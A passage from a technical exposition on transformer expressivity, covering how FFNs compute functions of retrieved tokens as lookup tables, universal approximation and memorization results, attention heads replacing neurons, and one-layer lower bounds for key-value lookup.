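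A high-dimensional space has many more nearly orthogonal directions than coordinates. If the dot products between these directions lie between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, reading one bit picks up an error of at most $\varepsilon$ from each other bit that is 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, up to five other bits can be 1 before the error exceeds the 1/4 that an FFN can safely round away. Overlapping slots therefore work well when a construction has many possible items but uses only a few at once. The FFN has to restore the bits before a head copies them, because the head would otherwise copy the interference too.

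## Computing any function of the retrieved tokens

Once $k$ heads have copied $k$ tokens into separate one-hot slots at a position, a two-layer ReLU network can compute any function of those tokens. It stores the function as a table, with one hidden neuron for each combination of symbols.

### One neuron per combination

Let $\Sigma$ be the alphabet, with $|\Sigma|$ symbols. Let $u^{(r)}_a$ be the coordinate of slot $r$ that equals 1 if the slot holds the symbol $a$, and 0 otherwise. The neuron for a combination $c = (c_1, \ldots, c_k)$ adds one coordinate from each slot and subtracts $k - 1$:

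$$h_c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{r=1}^{k} u^{(r)}_{c_r} - (k-1)\Big)$$

The sum is the number of slots that match $c$. If all of them match, the sum is $k$ and the neuron outputs 1. If at least one does not, the sum is at most $k-1$ and the neuron outputs 0. Exactly one neuron is therefore active, the one for the tokens that the heads retrieved. The second matrix multiplies each neuron's output by the value of the function $f$ for its combination:

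$$y = \sum_{c} f(c)\,h_c$$

Only one term of this sum is nonzero, and it equals $f$ of the retrieved tokens, which completes the proof. The value $f(c)$ can be a number or a vector, such as the one-hot code of an output symbol. The row of $W_1$ for $c$ contains $k$ ones, its bias is $-(k-1)$, and the column of $W_2$ for $c$ is $f(c)$.

Suppose a transformer must compute, at each position of A C A B D A D C A, whether the previous token equals the first token. One head fetches the previous token. Another always fetches the token at position 1, for example by using the first-position marker as its key. The FFN has 16 neurons, one for each ordered pair of the four symbols. The neurons for AA, BB, CC and DD have an output weight of 1, and the other twelve have an output weight of 0.

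| Position | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | A | C | A | B | D | A | C | D | C |
| First token | A | A | A | A | A | A | A | A | A |
| Active neuron | AA | CA | AA | BA | DA | AA | CA | DA | CA |
| Output | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At position 4, the AA neuron computes $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$. The CA neuron matches only the second slot and computes $0 + 1 - 1 = 0$. The BC neuron matches neither slot and computes $0 + 0 - 1 = -1$, which ReLU turns into 0. Every neuron also subtracts the first-position marker before applying ReLU, so the output is 0 at position 1, which has no previous token.

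### Inexact retrieval

With softmax, a slot holds a weighted average of one-hot codes, so its entries are nonnegative and add up to 1. Suppose each slot has a weight of at least $1 - \delta$ on the right symbol. (A lower temperature makes $\delta$ smaller.) If no entry of the table is larger than $M$ in absolute value, the output is off by at most

$$2k\delta M$$

The bound does not depend on the size of the alphabet, even though the table has $|\Sigma|^k - 1$ wrong neurons and many of them could be slightly active at once.

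To see why their outputs stay small in total, imagine drawing one symbol at random from each slot, with the slot's entries as probabilities. The probability of drawing the combination $c$ is the product of its $k$ entries. The probability that at least one draw differs from $c$ is at most the sum of the individual probabilities of a mismatch. The product is therefore at least

$$1 - \sum_r \big(1 - u^{(r)}_{c_r}\big) = \sum_r u^{(r)}_{c_r} - (k-1)$$

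The right-hand side is what the neuron computes before ReLU, so each neuron's output is at most the probability of its combination. The right combination has probability at least $1 - k\delta$, which leaves at most $k\delta$ for all the wrong ones together. The neurons for the wrong combinations therefore contribute an error of at most $k\delta M$. The neuron for the right combination outputs at least $1 - k\delta$ instead of 1, which adds at most another $k\delta M$.

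In the example, if both slots have a weight of 0.95 on A, the AA neuron outputs 0.9 instead of 1, and the bound allows an error of 0.2. Using two neurons per combination removes the error completely as long as $\delta \le 1/(4k)$. If $s_c$ is the sum of the $k$ coordinates, the pair computes

$$2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(s_c - k + \tfrac34\right) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(s_c - k + \tfrac14\right)$$

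For the right combination, $s_c$ is at least $k - 1/4$, and the pair outputs exactly 1. For a wrong one, $s_c$ is at most $k - 3/4$, and the pair outputs exactly 0.

### The size of the table

The table has $|\Sigma|^k$ neurons, which is 2,500 for two tokens from an alphabet of 50 symbols and 125,000 for three. With a vocabulary of 50,000, as in a language model, two tokens need 2.5 billion neurons. The number does not depend on the length of the input, so the same FFN works whether the two tokens are picked from ten or from a million.

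Encoding tokens in binary shortens the slots but doesn't reduce the number of token combinations to distinguish. Yang and colleagues give a version for functions of $m$ bits that uses $2^m$ neurons, one for each combination of bits. Each neuron computes the ReLU of 1 minus the number of input bits that differ from its combination, which is the same test as before with bits in place of symbols. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each slot needs 16 bits instead of 50,000 coordinates, but there are still 2.5 billion possible pairs of tokens.

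Any design that can compute an arbitrary function must store this much information. There are $2^{|\Sigma|^k}$ yes-or-no functions of $k$ symbols, so a family of networks that covers all of them needs at least $|\Sigma|^k$ bits of weights. For pairs from a vocabulary of 50,000, that is 2.5 billion bits, or about 310 megabytes.

### Smaller networks for functions with structure

Most functions that constructions need can be computed with fewer neurons than an arbitrary function requires. The simplest way to reduce the number is to delete every neuron whose output weight is zero. The equality test then needs neurons only for AA, BB, CC and DD, and with 50,000 symbols it needs 50,000 neurons instead of 2.5 billion. If most entries share a nonzero value, the output bias can supply it, and only the exceptions need neurons.

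Larger savings are possible when the answer depends on a sum or a difference. A ReLU neuron can change the slope of a function at any chosen point, so Yang and colleagues can build any continuous function of one number that consists of $p$ straight pieces from $p + 1$ neurons. For example, the parity of four bits depends only on their sum $s$, and a zigzag computes it:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-2) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-3)$$

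The zigzag gives 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 for sums from 0 to 4. For 20 bits it takes 20 neurons, while the full table takes about a million.

| Function | Formula | Neurons | Neurons in the full table |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two bits | $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$ | 2 | 4 |
| At least $r$ of $m$ bits are 1 | $\mathrm{ReLU}(s-r+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(s-r)$ | 2 | $2^m$ |
| Parity of $m$ bits | zigzag | $m$ | $2^m$ |
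| Symbol $x$ if $p = 1$, symbol $y$ if $p = 0$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+p-1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(y-p)$ in each coordinate | $2\lvert\Sigma\rvert$ | $2\lvert\Sigma\rvert^2$ |
| Two symbols numbered $x$ and $y$ are equal | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-y+1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-y) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-y-1)$ | 3 | $\lvert\Sigma\rvert^2$ |
| Minimum of two numbers | $x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-y)$ | 3 | no finite table |

(The minimum takes three neurons because the FFN has to write $x$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The maximum is $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(y-x)$.)

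The three-neuron equality test is sensitive to retrieval errors. $W_1$ can convert a one-hot slot to a number by giving A, B, C and D the weights 1, 2, 3 and 4. If retrieval puts a stray weight of $\delta$ on the wrong symbol, the number can shift by up to $3\delta$, or by up to $49{,}999\delta$ with 50,000 symbols. The version with one neuron per symbol doesn't have this problem, so a designer may prefer that larger network when retrieval is inexact.

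More complicated logic can use several layers. On bits, AND is the minimum, OR is the maximum, and NOT is $1 - x$, so a stack of FFNs can evaluate a logic circuit gate by gate. A transformer contains such a stack if the attention heads between the FFNs output zero. The number of neurons then grows with the number of gates rather than with the number of possible inputs.

Multiplication is harder. A ReLU network consists of flat pieces and the product $xy$ is curved, so no ReLU network of finite size can compute it exactly over a whole range of values. It can multiply a number between 0 and 1 by a bit, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + p - 1)$ equals $px$. For two arbitrary numbers, Yang and colleagues use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models:

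$$xy \approx \sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\,\big(\mathrm{GELU}(x+y) - \mathrm{GELU}(x) - \mathrm{GELU}(y)\big)$$

Near zero, GELU is close to a linear term plus a multiple of $z^2$. Since $(x+y)^2 - x^2 - y^2 = 2xy$, the formula $\sqrt{\pi/2}\,(\mathrm{GELU}(x+y) - \mathrm{GELU}(x) - \mathrm{GELU}(y))$ approximates $xy$. The error is at most $(|x|+|y|)^3/4$, so the inputs have to be small. For $1 \times 1$, the formula gives only 0.34, but dividing both inputs by 10 and multiplying the result by 100 gives 0.988.

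### Why exact comparisons need a margin

A test such as "is $x$ greater than 0?" should jump from 0 to 1 at a single point. An FFN is continuous, so its output has to pass through all the values in between. Yang and colleagues therefore choose a margin $\varepsilon$ and compute

$$\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}$$

This is 0 for $x \le 0$, 1 for $x \ge \varepsilon$, and rises linearly in between. The test is exact only if $x$ never falls strictly between 0 and $\varepsilon$.

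Whole numbers satisfy this with $\varepsilon = 1$, which is why the formulas in the table above are exact. Averages are harder. Suppose a head at position 10 of the running example computes that 0.4 of the tokens are A's and 0.3 are C's, and the FFN must decide whether there are more A's. The difference is 0.1, so a margin of 0.1 works. At position 1,000 the difference can be as small as 0.001, and the same FFN would output 0.01 instead of 1. A fixed margin therefore fails on long enough inputs, and a margin that shrinks with the length requires the weight $1/\varepsilon$ to grow.

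Another option is to supply the margin as an input. If $1/i$ is available at position $i$, the FFN can compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1/i)$ with fixed weights. The result is exactly 0 for "no" and exactly $1/i$ for "yes". The drawback is that later layers have to work with a small value for "yes".

### Functions of a whole sequence

For inputs of a fixed length $n$, a layer can have one head for each position. Head $r$ always fetches the token at position $r$, so the last position receives the whole input in $n$ separate slots. A table with $|\Sigma|^n$ neurons can then compute any function of the input, so one layer is enough even for functions that seem to need many steps of reasoning.

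The number of neurons in the table grows exponentially with the number of tokens. For ten tokens from a four-letter alphabet the table has 1,048,576 neurons, and for twenty tokens it has about 1.1 trillion. By the counting argument, most functions need a network nearly this large, whatever the design. A family of networks that can compute every yes-or-no function of ten such tokens needs 1,048,576 bits of weights per network. With 20 fewer bits, the family can compute at most one in a million of these functions.

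*The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation* shows that a single head can replace the $n$ heads if it is wide enough to carry the entire input, but the FFN must then do all the computation. The paper also considers functions of $D$ quantities, each a minimum over many tokens. With $D$ heads of width 2, the number of parameters needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ grows like a power of $1/\varepsilon$ whose exponent does not depend on input length. With fewer heads, the exponent grows in proportion to the length. For two quantities, 1,000 tokens and one head of width 2, the lower bound on the number of parameters grows like $1/\varepsilon^{61}$, assuming that no weight exceeds 1 in absolute value.

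### Universal approximation

Universal approximation theorems extend the table to inputs that are vectors of real numbers. *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* (Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2019) proved the first such theorem for transformers. It shows that transformers with position embeddings can approximate any continuous function on sequences of a fixed length $n$ with bounded entries. The error is small on average over all inputs, though it may be large on a few. Each layer in the proof has two heads of width 1 and an FFN of four neurons, and only the number of layers grows as the allowed error shrinks.

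Their network first uses FFN layers to round every coordinate to a grid with spacing $\delta$, which leaves finitely many possible inputs. Attention layers then compute a "contextual mapping", which gives each token a number that identifies both the token and the sequence it is in. For example, "I" must get different numbers in "I am happy" and "I am Bob". Finally, more FFN layers turn each number into the desired output.

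The middle stage is easiest to see for two tokens with one coordinate each and $\delta = 1/4$. For each grid value in increasing order, one attention layer takes the tokens with that value and raises them by $1/\delta = 4$ times the difference between the largest and smallest current values. Starting from (¼, ½), the first token rises by $4 \times ¼$ to 1.25. The second then rises by $4 \times (1.25 - 0.5)$ to 3.5. The largest number at the end is different for every pair:

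| Tokens | (0, ¼) | (¼, ½) | (½, ¾) | (0, ½) | (¼, ¾) | (0, ¾) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest number at the end | 3.25 | 3.5 | 3.75 | 6.5 | 6.75 | 9.75 |

One more attention layer adds a large multiple of this number to both tokens, so each token carries an identifier for the whole sequence. The mapping fails for sequences that contain the same vector twice, but these are a negligible fraction of inputs when $\delta$ is small. It also ignores the order of the tokens, so the general theorem needs position embeddings.

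The third stage is also a lookup table, but its entries are spread over the network's depth instead of its width. If each token has $d$ coordinates, it can take $(1/\delta)^d$ values on the grid, and the network needs on the order of $n(1/\delta)^{dn}$ layers. For ten tokens with one coordinate each and a spacing of 0.1, that is about 100 billion layers. Yun and colleagues point out that the exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case, because the network has to store a separate value for every cell of the grid.

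Later work moved the cost back into the FFN. Kajitsuka and Sato (2023), in *Are Transformers with One Layer Self-Attention Using Low-Rank Weight Matrices Universal Approximators?*, proved that a single softmax head is enough if there is one FFN before it and one after it. Their head derives its scores and values from the same one-dimensional projection of the tokens. If the scores are $a_1, \ldots, a_n$, its output is proportional to

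$$\frac{\sum_j a_j e^{a_j}}{\sum_m e^{a_m}}$$

When the possible scores are far enough apart, different sets of tokens always give different values, so this one number identifies the context.

Hard attention cannot do this in one layer without further information. Kajitsuka and Sato consider four tokens that are multiples of the same vector, $\alpha_1 v$ to $\alpha_4 v$ in increasing order. Unless all scores tie, any hard-attention head selects either the smallest or the largest token present, so its output at the position of $\alpha_1 v$ is the same for $(\alpha_1 v, \alpha_2 v, \alpha_4 v)$ as for $(\alpha_1 v, \alpha_3 v, \alpha_4 v)$. If all scores tie, the head averages all positions, a case the proof does not treat separately. Selection has the same limitation when the keys are just the position number $j$. The construction with one head per position is not affected, because it can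 use the circle or the parabola instead.

Those two sequences have different averages, but the longer sequences $(v, 2v, 5v, 6v)$ and $(v, 3v, 4v, 6v)$ have the same smallest token, largest token and average.

The softmax proof avoids this problem but relies on extremely small differences. For sequences of three different tokens from a four-letter one-hot alphabet, it guarantees only that the identifiers of different contexts are more than about $10^{-3137}$ apart, while the smallest positive number in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic is about $10^{-324}$. The actual differences may be much larger than the guarantee. Kajitsuka and Sato trained a one-layer transformer with these one-dimensional heads to label names in a standard news dataset, and it reached 98.7% accuracy on its training data after 800 passes. Models with three and six layers learned faster.

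### Memorizing a limited number of examples

If a network only has to be right on $N$ given inputs, its table can have one neuron for each of them, which reduces the number of neurons from $|\Sigma|^n$ to $N$. Deeper networks can use far fewer parameters. Kajitsuka and Sato (2024), in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, proved that a transformer can memorize one label for each of $N$ sequences with about $\sqrt{N}$ parameters, up to logarithmic factors, and that at least on the order of $\sqrt{N}$ are necessary.

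Their network is only 14 units wide but about $\sqrt{N}$ layers deep, and just one of its layers uses attention. An FFN first assigns a number to each token, chosen so that different sequences have different sums. The attention layer averages these numbers, and a deep FFN maps the average to the label. The proof requires the token vectors to be a minimum distance apart. An older result by Sontag shows that at least $(N-1)/2$ parameters are necessary without that condition.

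Roughly a thousand parameters can store a million yes-or-no labels, which contain a million bits of information, because each parameter has about a thousand bits. In general, $N$ labels take about $\sqrt{N}$ parameters with about $\sqrt{N}$ bits each. If every parameter has a fixed number of bits, as in real models, the same counting shows that the number of parameters must grow in proportion to $N$. *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* (2025) likewise finds that some sets of $N$ strings require about $N$ parameters, whether or not the transformer can write intermediate tokens.

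When every token in a sequence needs its own label, Kajitsuka and Sato's upper bound rises to about $\sqrt{nN}$, and they prove that hard-attention transformers cannot do substantially better. One averaging layer is enough to identify the sequences, so they conclude that the bottleneck is the FFN, which must map each token in its context to a label.

Experiments on functions of two tokens show how much a trained network can compress the table. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, trained one-layer transformers on random facts, in which a subject and a relation together determine an object. They searched for the smallest width at which the model memorized every fact:

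| Subjects × relations | Facts | Smallest width (average of three runs) | Neurons in the FFN | Neurons in a full table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 × 96 | 9,216 | 45 | 180 | 9,216 |
| 16,640 × 3 | 49,920 | 19 | 76 | 49,920 |

The second model has only 4,617 parameters outside its embeddings, but the embeddings contain the other 99%. It stores about 2.2 bits per parameter when the embeddings are included. Much of the table is therefore stored in the subjects' vectors. The first model has only 192 such vectors, and its network has to be wider even though it stores fewer facts.

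Finding these compact solutions took up to 40,000 passes over the data and an extensive search for good training settings. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the models had to be much wider. Datasets with regularities, such as relations that hold in both directions, needed smaller models than random facts did, but only with full tuning.

### Why universality predicts little about a small model

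In a universality theorem, the size of the network can depend on the function and the required accuracy, so the theorem does not determine which functions a small model of fixed size can compute. The theorem also covers only one input length at a time. For example, one layer can compute PARITY on strings of any fixed length, but no single one-layer transformer can compute it for all lengths.

Universality also does little to distinguish between architectures because, as Yun and colleagues note, any component that computes contextual mappings could replace attention in their proof. They also tried simpler components that compute such mappings only partially, such as convolutions, which mix only nearby tokens. Replacing the first one or two attention layers of a 12-layer language model with convolutions improved performance, but replacing more layers reduced it, and the theorem predicts neither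 result.

Bounds for particular kinds of functions are more useful. A function of two retrieved symbols from an alphabet of 50 needs two heads and at most 2,500 neurons at any input length, if the heads can retrieve the symbols accurately. A function of all 1,000 tokens in an input may need just as few heads and neurons if it depends only on the tokens' average, but it may need impractically many if it has no structure.

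### Attention heads in place of neurons

The FFN is convenient for all this, but attention heads can take over its work. Huben and Morris (2023), in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads*, prove that one head of width 1 can do exactly what one neuron does if the activation function is SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU defined by

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(x) = x\,\sigma(x), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

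The construction adds a "bias token" to the input and uses a mask that lets each position attend only to itself and to this token. Let $x$ be the number the neuron would pass to its activation function. The head gives the current position a score of 0 and the bias token a score of $-x$, so softmax assigns them weights of $\sigma(x)$ and $\sigma(-x)$. The current position has the value $x$ and the bias token has the value 0, so the weighted average is $x\,\sigma(x)$, which $W_O$ multiplies by the neuron's output weights. The result is nonlinear because the attention weights depend on $x$; with fixed weights, the head could only take a fixed average of the values.

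ReLU must be approximated, here by $\mathrm{SiLU}(\beta x)/\beta$, which differs from $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ by at most $0.2785/\beta$. In a lookup table with exact retrieval, the error is much smaller because all inputs to ReLU are whole numbers. With $\beta = 10$, the active neuron outputs 0.99995 instead of 1, and neurons that match all but one symbol output exactly 0.

The conversion needs one attention head for each neuron. Huben and Morris note that many transformers have four neurons for every coordinate of the residual stream, so a layer of width 512 would need 2,048 additional heads, compared with the eight heads of width 64 that it might normally have. The table for pairs from a vocabulary of 50,000 would need 2.5 billion. The special mask is another obstacle, because standard language models let each position attend to all earlier ones. However, Huben and Morris show that a slightly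 larger network can use its weights to imitate any mask as closely as desired. They propose the conversion mainly as an aid to interpretability research, because some methods in that field work only on transformers without FFNs.

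## Looking up a value by its key in one layer

In a key-value lookup, the input lists the entries of a table, the last token is a key, and the model must output that key's value. Strobl and colleagues study this task in the 2025 paper where they used the circle code. Each of their tables is a function $f$ that assigns every key from 0 to $n-1$ a value in the same range, so they call the task function evaluation. They ask when a single attention layer can do it without growing much as $n$ grows, and the answer depends on how the input presents the table.

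### Five input formats

Take the table with $f(0) = 2$, $f(1) = 2$, $f(2) = 3$ and $f(3) = 1$, and suppose that the last token asks for key 2. The correct output is 3. The five formats present this input as follows:

| Format | Input | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| Values only | 2 2 3 1, then 2 | $n + 1$ |
| Pairs in order | (0,2) (1,2) (2,3) (3,1), then 2 | $n + 1$ |
| Shuffled pairs | (0,2) (2,3) (1,2) (3,1), then 2 | $n + 1$ |
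| Adjacent, in order | 0 2 1 2 2 3 3 1, then 2 | $2n + 1$ |
| Adjacent, shuffled | 0 2 2 3 1 2 3 1, then 2 | $2n + 1$ |

A key and its value share a position in the two pair formats, while each value comes one position after its key in the adjacent formats. The order of a shuffled table can change between inputs.

In the first four formats, a single hard-attention head of width 4 can look up the value without an FFN, using a number of bits per coordinate that grows like $\log n$. No one-layer transformer of comparable size can do this in the adjacent, shuffled format.

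### Shuffled pairs, worked out

The construction turns each number $k$ into a point $c_k$ on the circle. With four points, these are

$$c_0 = (1, 0), \quad c_1 = (0, 1), \quad c_2 = (-1, 0), \quad c_3 = (0, -1)$$

The vector at each position has a slot for the key and a slot for the value. At the last position, the key slot holds the key that the input asks for, and the value slot is empty. The five vectors are

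$$x_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \\ -1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad x_2 = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 0 \\ 0 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad x_3 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \\ -1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad x_4 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ -1 \\ 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad x_5 = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 0 \\ 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Queries and keys both read the first slot, and the value matrix moves the second slot to the front:

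$$W_Q = W_K = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & I \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The query at position 5 is therefore $(-1, 0)$, and its dot products with the keys are:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | (0,2) | (2,3) | (1,2) | (3,1) | asks for 2 |
| Key vector | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) |
| Score before division by $\sqrt2$ | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

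(The paper's appendix swaps the scores of positions 1 and 4. It also gives position 5 a key of (0, 0), which hides the tie between positions 2 and 5.)

Position 5 always ties with the correct entry, because its query and its key are the same vector. Leftmost hard attention breaks the tie in favour of position 2 and copies $(0, -1, 0, 0)$. The output step takes the dot products of the first two coordinates with $c_0$ to $c_3$, which are 0, −1, 0 and 1, so the output is 3.

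Average-hard attention also gives the right answer. The value slot of position 5 is empty, so the tie only halves the retrieved vector, and $c_3$ still matches it best. Rightmost attention would select position 5 and retrieve nothing. Softmax with these weights retrieves about (−0.23, −0.16), which is closest to $c_2$, so it outputs 2. Doubling $W_Q$ corrects this for four entries, but larger tables need larger multipliers.

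This construction doesn't use position numbers, so the pairs can appear in any order and the model needs no position embedding.

### When the position reveals the key

In the values-only format, position $j$ holds $f(j-1)$, and the position embedding can supply the missing key. It puts $c_{j-1}$ into the second slot, while the token itself is in the first. The head then takes its query from the token slot and its keys from the position slot:

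$$W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & I \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The circle needs $n + 1$ points here, so that the last position has an address of its own.

The same matrices work for the adjacent format when the keys are in order. The position embedding stores each key's address at the position of its value and leaves the address slot empty at all other positions, so the head never uses the keys written in the input. In the input 0 2 1 2 2 3 3 1, position 6 has the address $c_2$, so the query for key 2 scores 1 there and retrieves the value 3.

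These two formats do require position embeddings, because the correct answer depends on the order of the tokens.

### Why adjacent, shuffled keys are harder

In the input 0 2 2 3 1 2 3 1, the correct value is the 3 at position 4. The vector at that position contains the number 3 and the position number 4, but not the key, 2. A head can find the key at position 3, but the value isn't there. A position's attention score depends only on the query and on that position's own vector, so the key at position 3 cannot raise the score of position 4.

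An attention mechanism that scores two positions jointly would avoid this problem. Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues (2025), in *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers*, propose one in which position $i$ gives a score to each pair of positions $j$ and $k$:

$$f_i \cdot g_j + g_j \cdot h_k + h_k \cdot f_i$$

Here $f$, $g$ and $h$ are three linear images of the vectors. For the lookup, the first term could match the query with a key at position $j$, and the second could check that $k = j + 1$. The paper proves that one such layer of constant size can compute the composition of two functions at an input $x$ from tables of their values, which one small layer of standard attention cannot do. The layer's running time grows like $n^{2.37}$ with the best known matrix multiplication algorithms, compared with $n^2$ for standard attention.

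### A lower bound from a two-person game

Standard attention can still solve the adjacent, shuffled format in one layer if the layer is large enough. To find out how large, Strobl and colleagues adapt an argument about a similar task, with bits as values, from *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024).

Suppose Alice knows the list of values and Bob knows the order of the keys. Alice sends Bob one message, and Bob must name the value of key 0. Alice doesn't know where key 0 is, so her message has to determine the entire list. If two different lists led to the same message, Bob would give the same answer for both, and he would be wrong about one of them whenever key 0 is at a position where they differ. There are $n^n$ possible lists, so the message needs at least $n \log_2 n$ bits, which is 8 bits for four entries.

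A one-layer transformer would give Alice and Bob a way to play this game. Suppose the last token always asks for key 0. The output of a head at that position is a fraction whose numerator and denominator can each be split into two parts:

$$a = \frac{A + B}{Z_A + Z_B}, \qquad A = \sum_{j \text{ holds a value}} e^{s_j} v_j, \qquad Z_A = \sum_{j \text{ holds a value}} e^{s_j}$$

$B$ and $Z_B$ are the same sums over the other positions. Alice can compute $A$ and $Z_A$ by herself, because each term depends only on the query, the position and the token at that position. She sends Bob $A/Z_A$ and $\ln Z_A$ for every head. Bob combines these with $B$ and $Z_B$, runs the FFN and reads off the answer.

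The length of the message depends on how accurately Alice has to send her numbers. Suppose that the transformer's answers do not change if embeddings, queries, keys, values and head outputs are rounded to $p$ bits. Sanford and colleagues show that Alice can then round her numbers to $3p$ bits, which leaves Bob's result for each head accurate to within $2^{-p}$. With $h$ heads of width $d$, Strobl and colleagues count $3hdp$ bits in total. The message must have at least $n \log_2 n$ bits, so

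$$h\,d\,p \ \ge\ \frac{n \log_2 n}{3}$$

(Alice actually sends $d + 1$ numbers per head, and Sanford and colleagues leave the constant unspecified, so the 3 is approximate.)

With 16-bit numbers, the number of heads $h$ times the width $d$ must be at least about 208 for a table of 1,000 entries, and about 415,000 for a million entries. This assumes that every head outputs $d$ independent numbers. Most real transformers divide the width among their heads, so Alice would only have to send $d + h$ numbers. By the same argument, $d + h$, rather than $h$ times $d$, must then be at least this large.

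The bound rests on three assumptions:

- The model has only one attention layer and answers at the last position.
- Rounding to $p$ bits does not change any answer.
- The model is correct for every table and every order of the keys.

It assumes nothing about the position embedding or the size of the FFN, because Bob may perform any computation once he has the message.

The third assumption can be weakened. For random tables in random order, Strobl and colleagues show that if $n$ is large enough, the probability of a wrong answer is at least

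$$\frac{n \log_2 n - 3hdp}{3\,n \log_2 n}$$

A layer half the required size must therefore fail on at least one table in six. Under the formula, this minimum never exceeds one in three, even for tiny models that can do little better than guess.

The game does not rule out small layers for the other formats. When a key and its value share a position, each term $e^{s_j} v_j$ depends on both, so neither player can compute it alone. When the keys are in a fixed order, the only information Bob could have that Alice lacks is the query, which is the key that the last token specifies, and Alice needs the query to compute her scores.

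### Unlimited precision

The bound on $hdp$ allows a narrow layer to compensate with very precise numbers. Other proofs show that precision alone is not enough if the FFN is also small. Kozachinskiy (2024) gave the first such proof in *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision*, and Kozachinskiy and colleagues turned it into a general theorem.

The theorem uses the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of yes-or-no functions is. A family shatters a set of $m$ inputs if, for each of the $2^m$ ways to label them yes or no, some function in the family gives those labels. The VC dimension is the largest $m$ for which the family shatters some set of $m$ inputs.

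To apply VC dimension to a single function of $n$ tokens, Kozachinskiy and colleagues divide the positions into two groups. Each way of filling the second group gives a function of the tokens in the first group, and these functions form a family. The splitting VC dimension is the largest VC dimension of this family over all divisions.

For the lookup, the yes-or-no question can be whether $f(0) = 0$, with the keys in the first group and the values in the second. In a table with three entries, the key orders 0 1 2, 1 0 2 and 2 1 0 put key 0 in first, second and third place. The values 0, 1, 0 then produce the answers yes, no, yes. Other lists of values produce every other pattern of answers, so the values shatter the three orders. The same construction works for any $n$, so the splitting VC dimension is at least $n$.

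A small transformer layer cannot be that flexible. Its output depends on the values only through $A$ and $Z_A$, which together contain $h(d+1)$ real numbers, and the FFN performs a limited number of additions, multiplications and comparisons on the result. Goldberg and Jerrum proved that the VC dimension of such a family is at most a polynomial in the number of real parameters and the number of steps. Strobl and colleagues conclude that either the number of heads, the width or the number of FFN parameters must be at least $c\,n^{\epsilon}$ for some positive constants $c$ and $\epsilon$.

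This holds even for exact real numbers, but the theorem does not give values for the constants, so it cannot be used to calculate a figure like the 208 above. The theorem also has to limit the FFN because, as Kozachinskiy explains, softmax with unlimited precision can encode the whole input in the digits of a number, and a large enough FFN can compute any function from that number.

For some tasks, extra precision does replace width. To decide whether the bits $a_1 \ldots a_k b_k \ldots b_1$ form a palindrome, a head can compute a number proportional to

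$$(a_1 - b_1) + \frac{a_2 - b_2}{10} + \frac{a_3 - b_3}{100} + \dots$$

This is zero exactly when the string is a palindrome, which a very small FFN can check. A layer of constant size can therefore solve the task with a number of bits proportional to the string's length, but the communication argument shows that a layer with few bits must be wide.

### Packing the whole input into one vector

A softmax construction shows that the communication bound has the right order of growth. Its head copies the entire input into one vector of width $2n + 2$, and the FFN then does the lookup.

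The first $2n + 1$ coordinates at each position contain a one-hot code of the position, and the last contains $\ln(v+1)$, where $v$ is the token. Every query is $(0, \ldots, 0, 1)$, apart from a factor that cancels the division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}$. (The paper prints a query that reads the first coordinate, but it has to read the last.) The keys are the full vectors, so position $j$ has a score of $\ln(v_j + 1)$. Softmax reverses the logarithm:

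$$\alpha_j = \frac{v_j + 1}{S}, \qquad S = \sum_m (v_m + 1)$$

The value at each position is its one-hot code, so the head outputs the list of all attention weights. For 0 2 2 3 1 2 3 1 followed by the query 2, $S$ is 25 and the list is

$$\tfrac{1}{25}\,(1,\ 3,\ 3,\ 4,\ 2,\ 3,\ 4,\ 2,\ 3)$$

An FFN can recover the tokens from this. The keys are always 0, 1, 2 and 3 in some order, so their entries add up to $10/S$. Here they add up to 0.4, so $S = 25$. The last entry then identifies the query as 2, the third entry shows that key 2 is at position 3, and the fourth shows that its value is 3.

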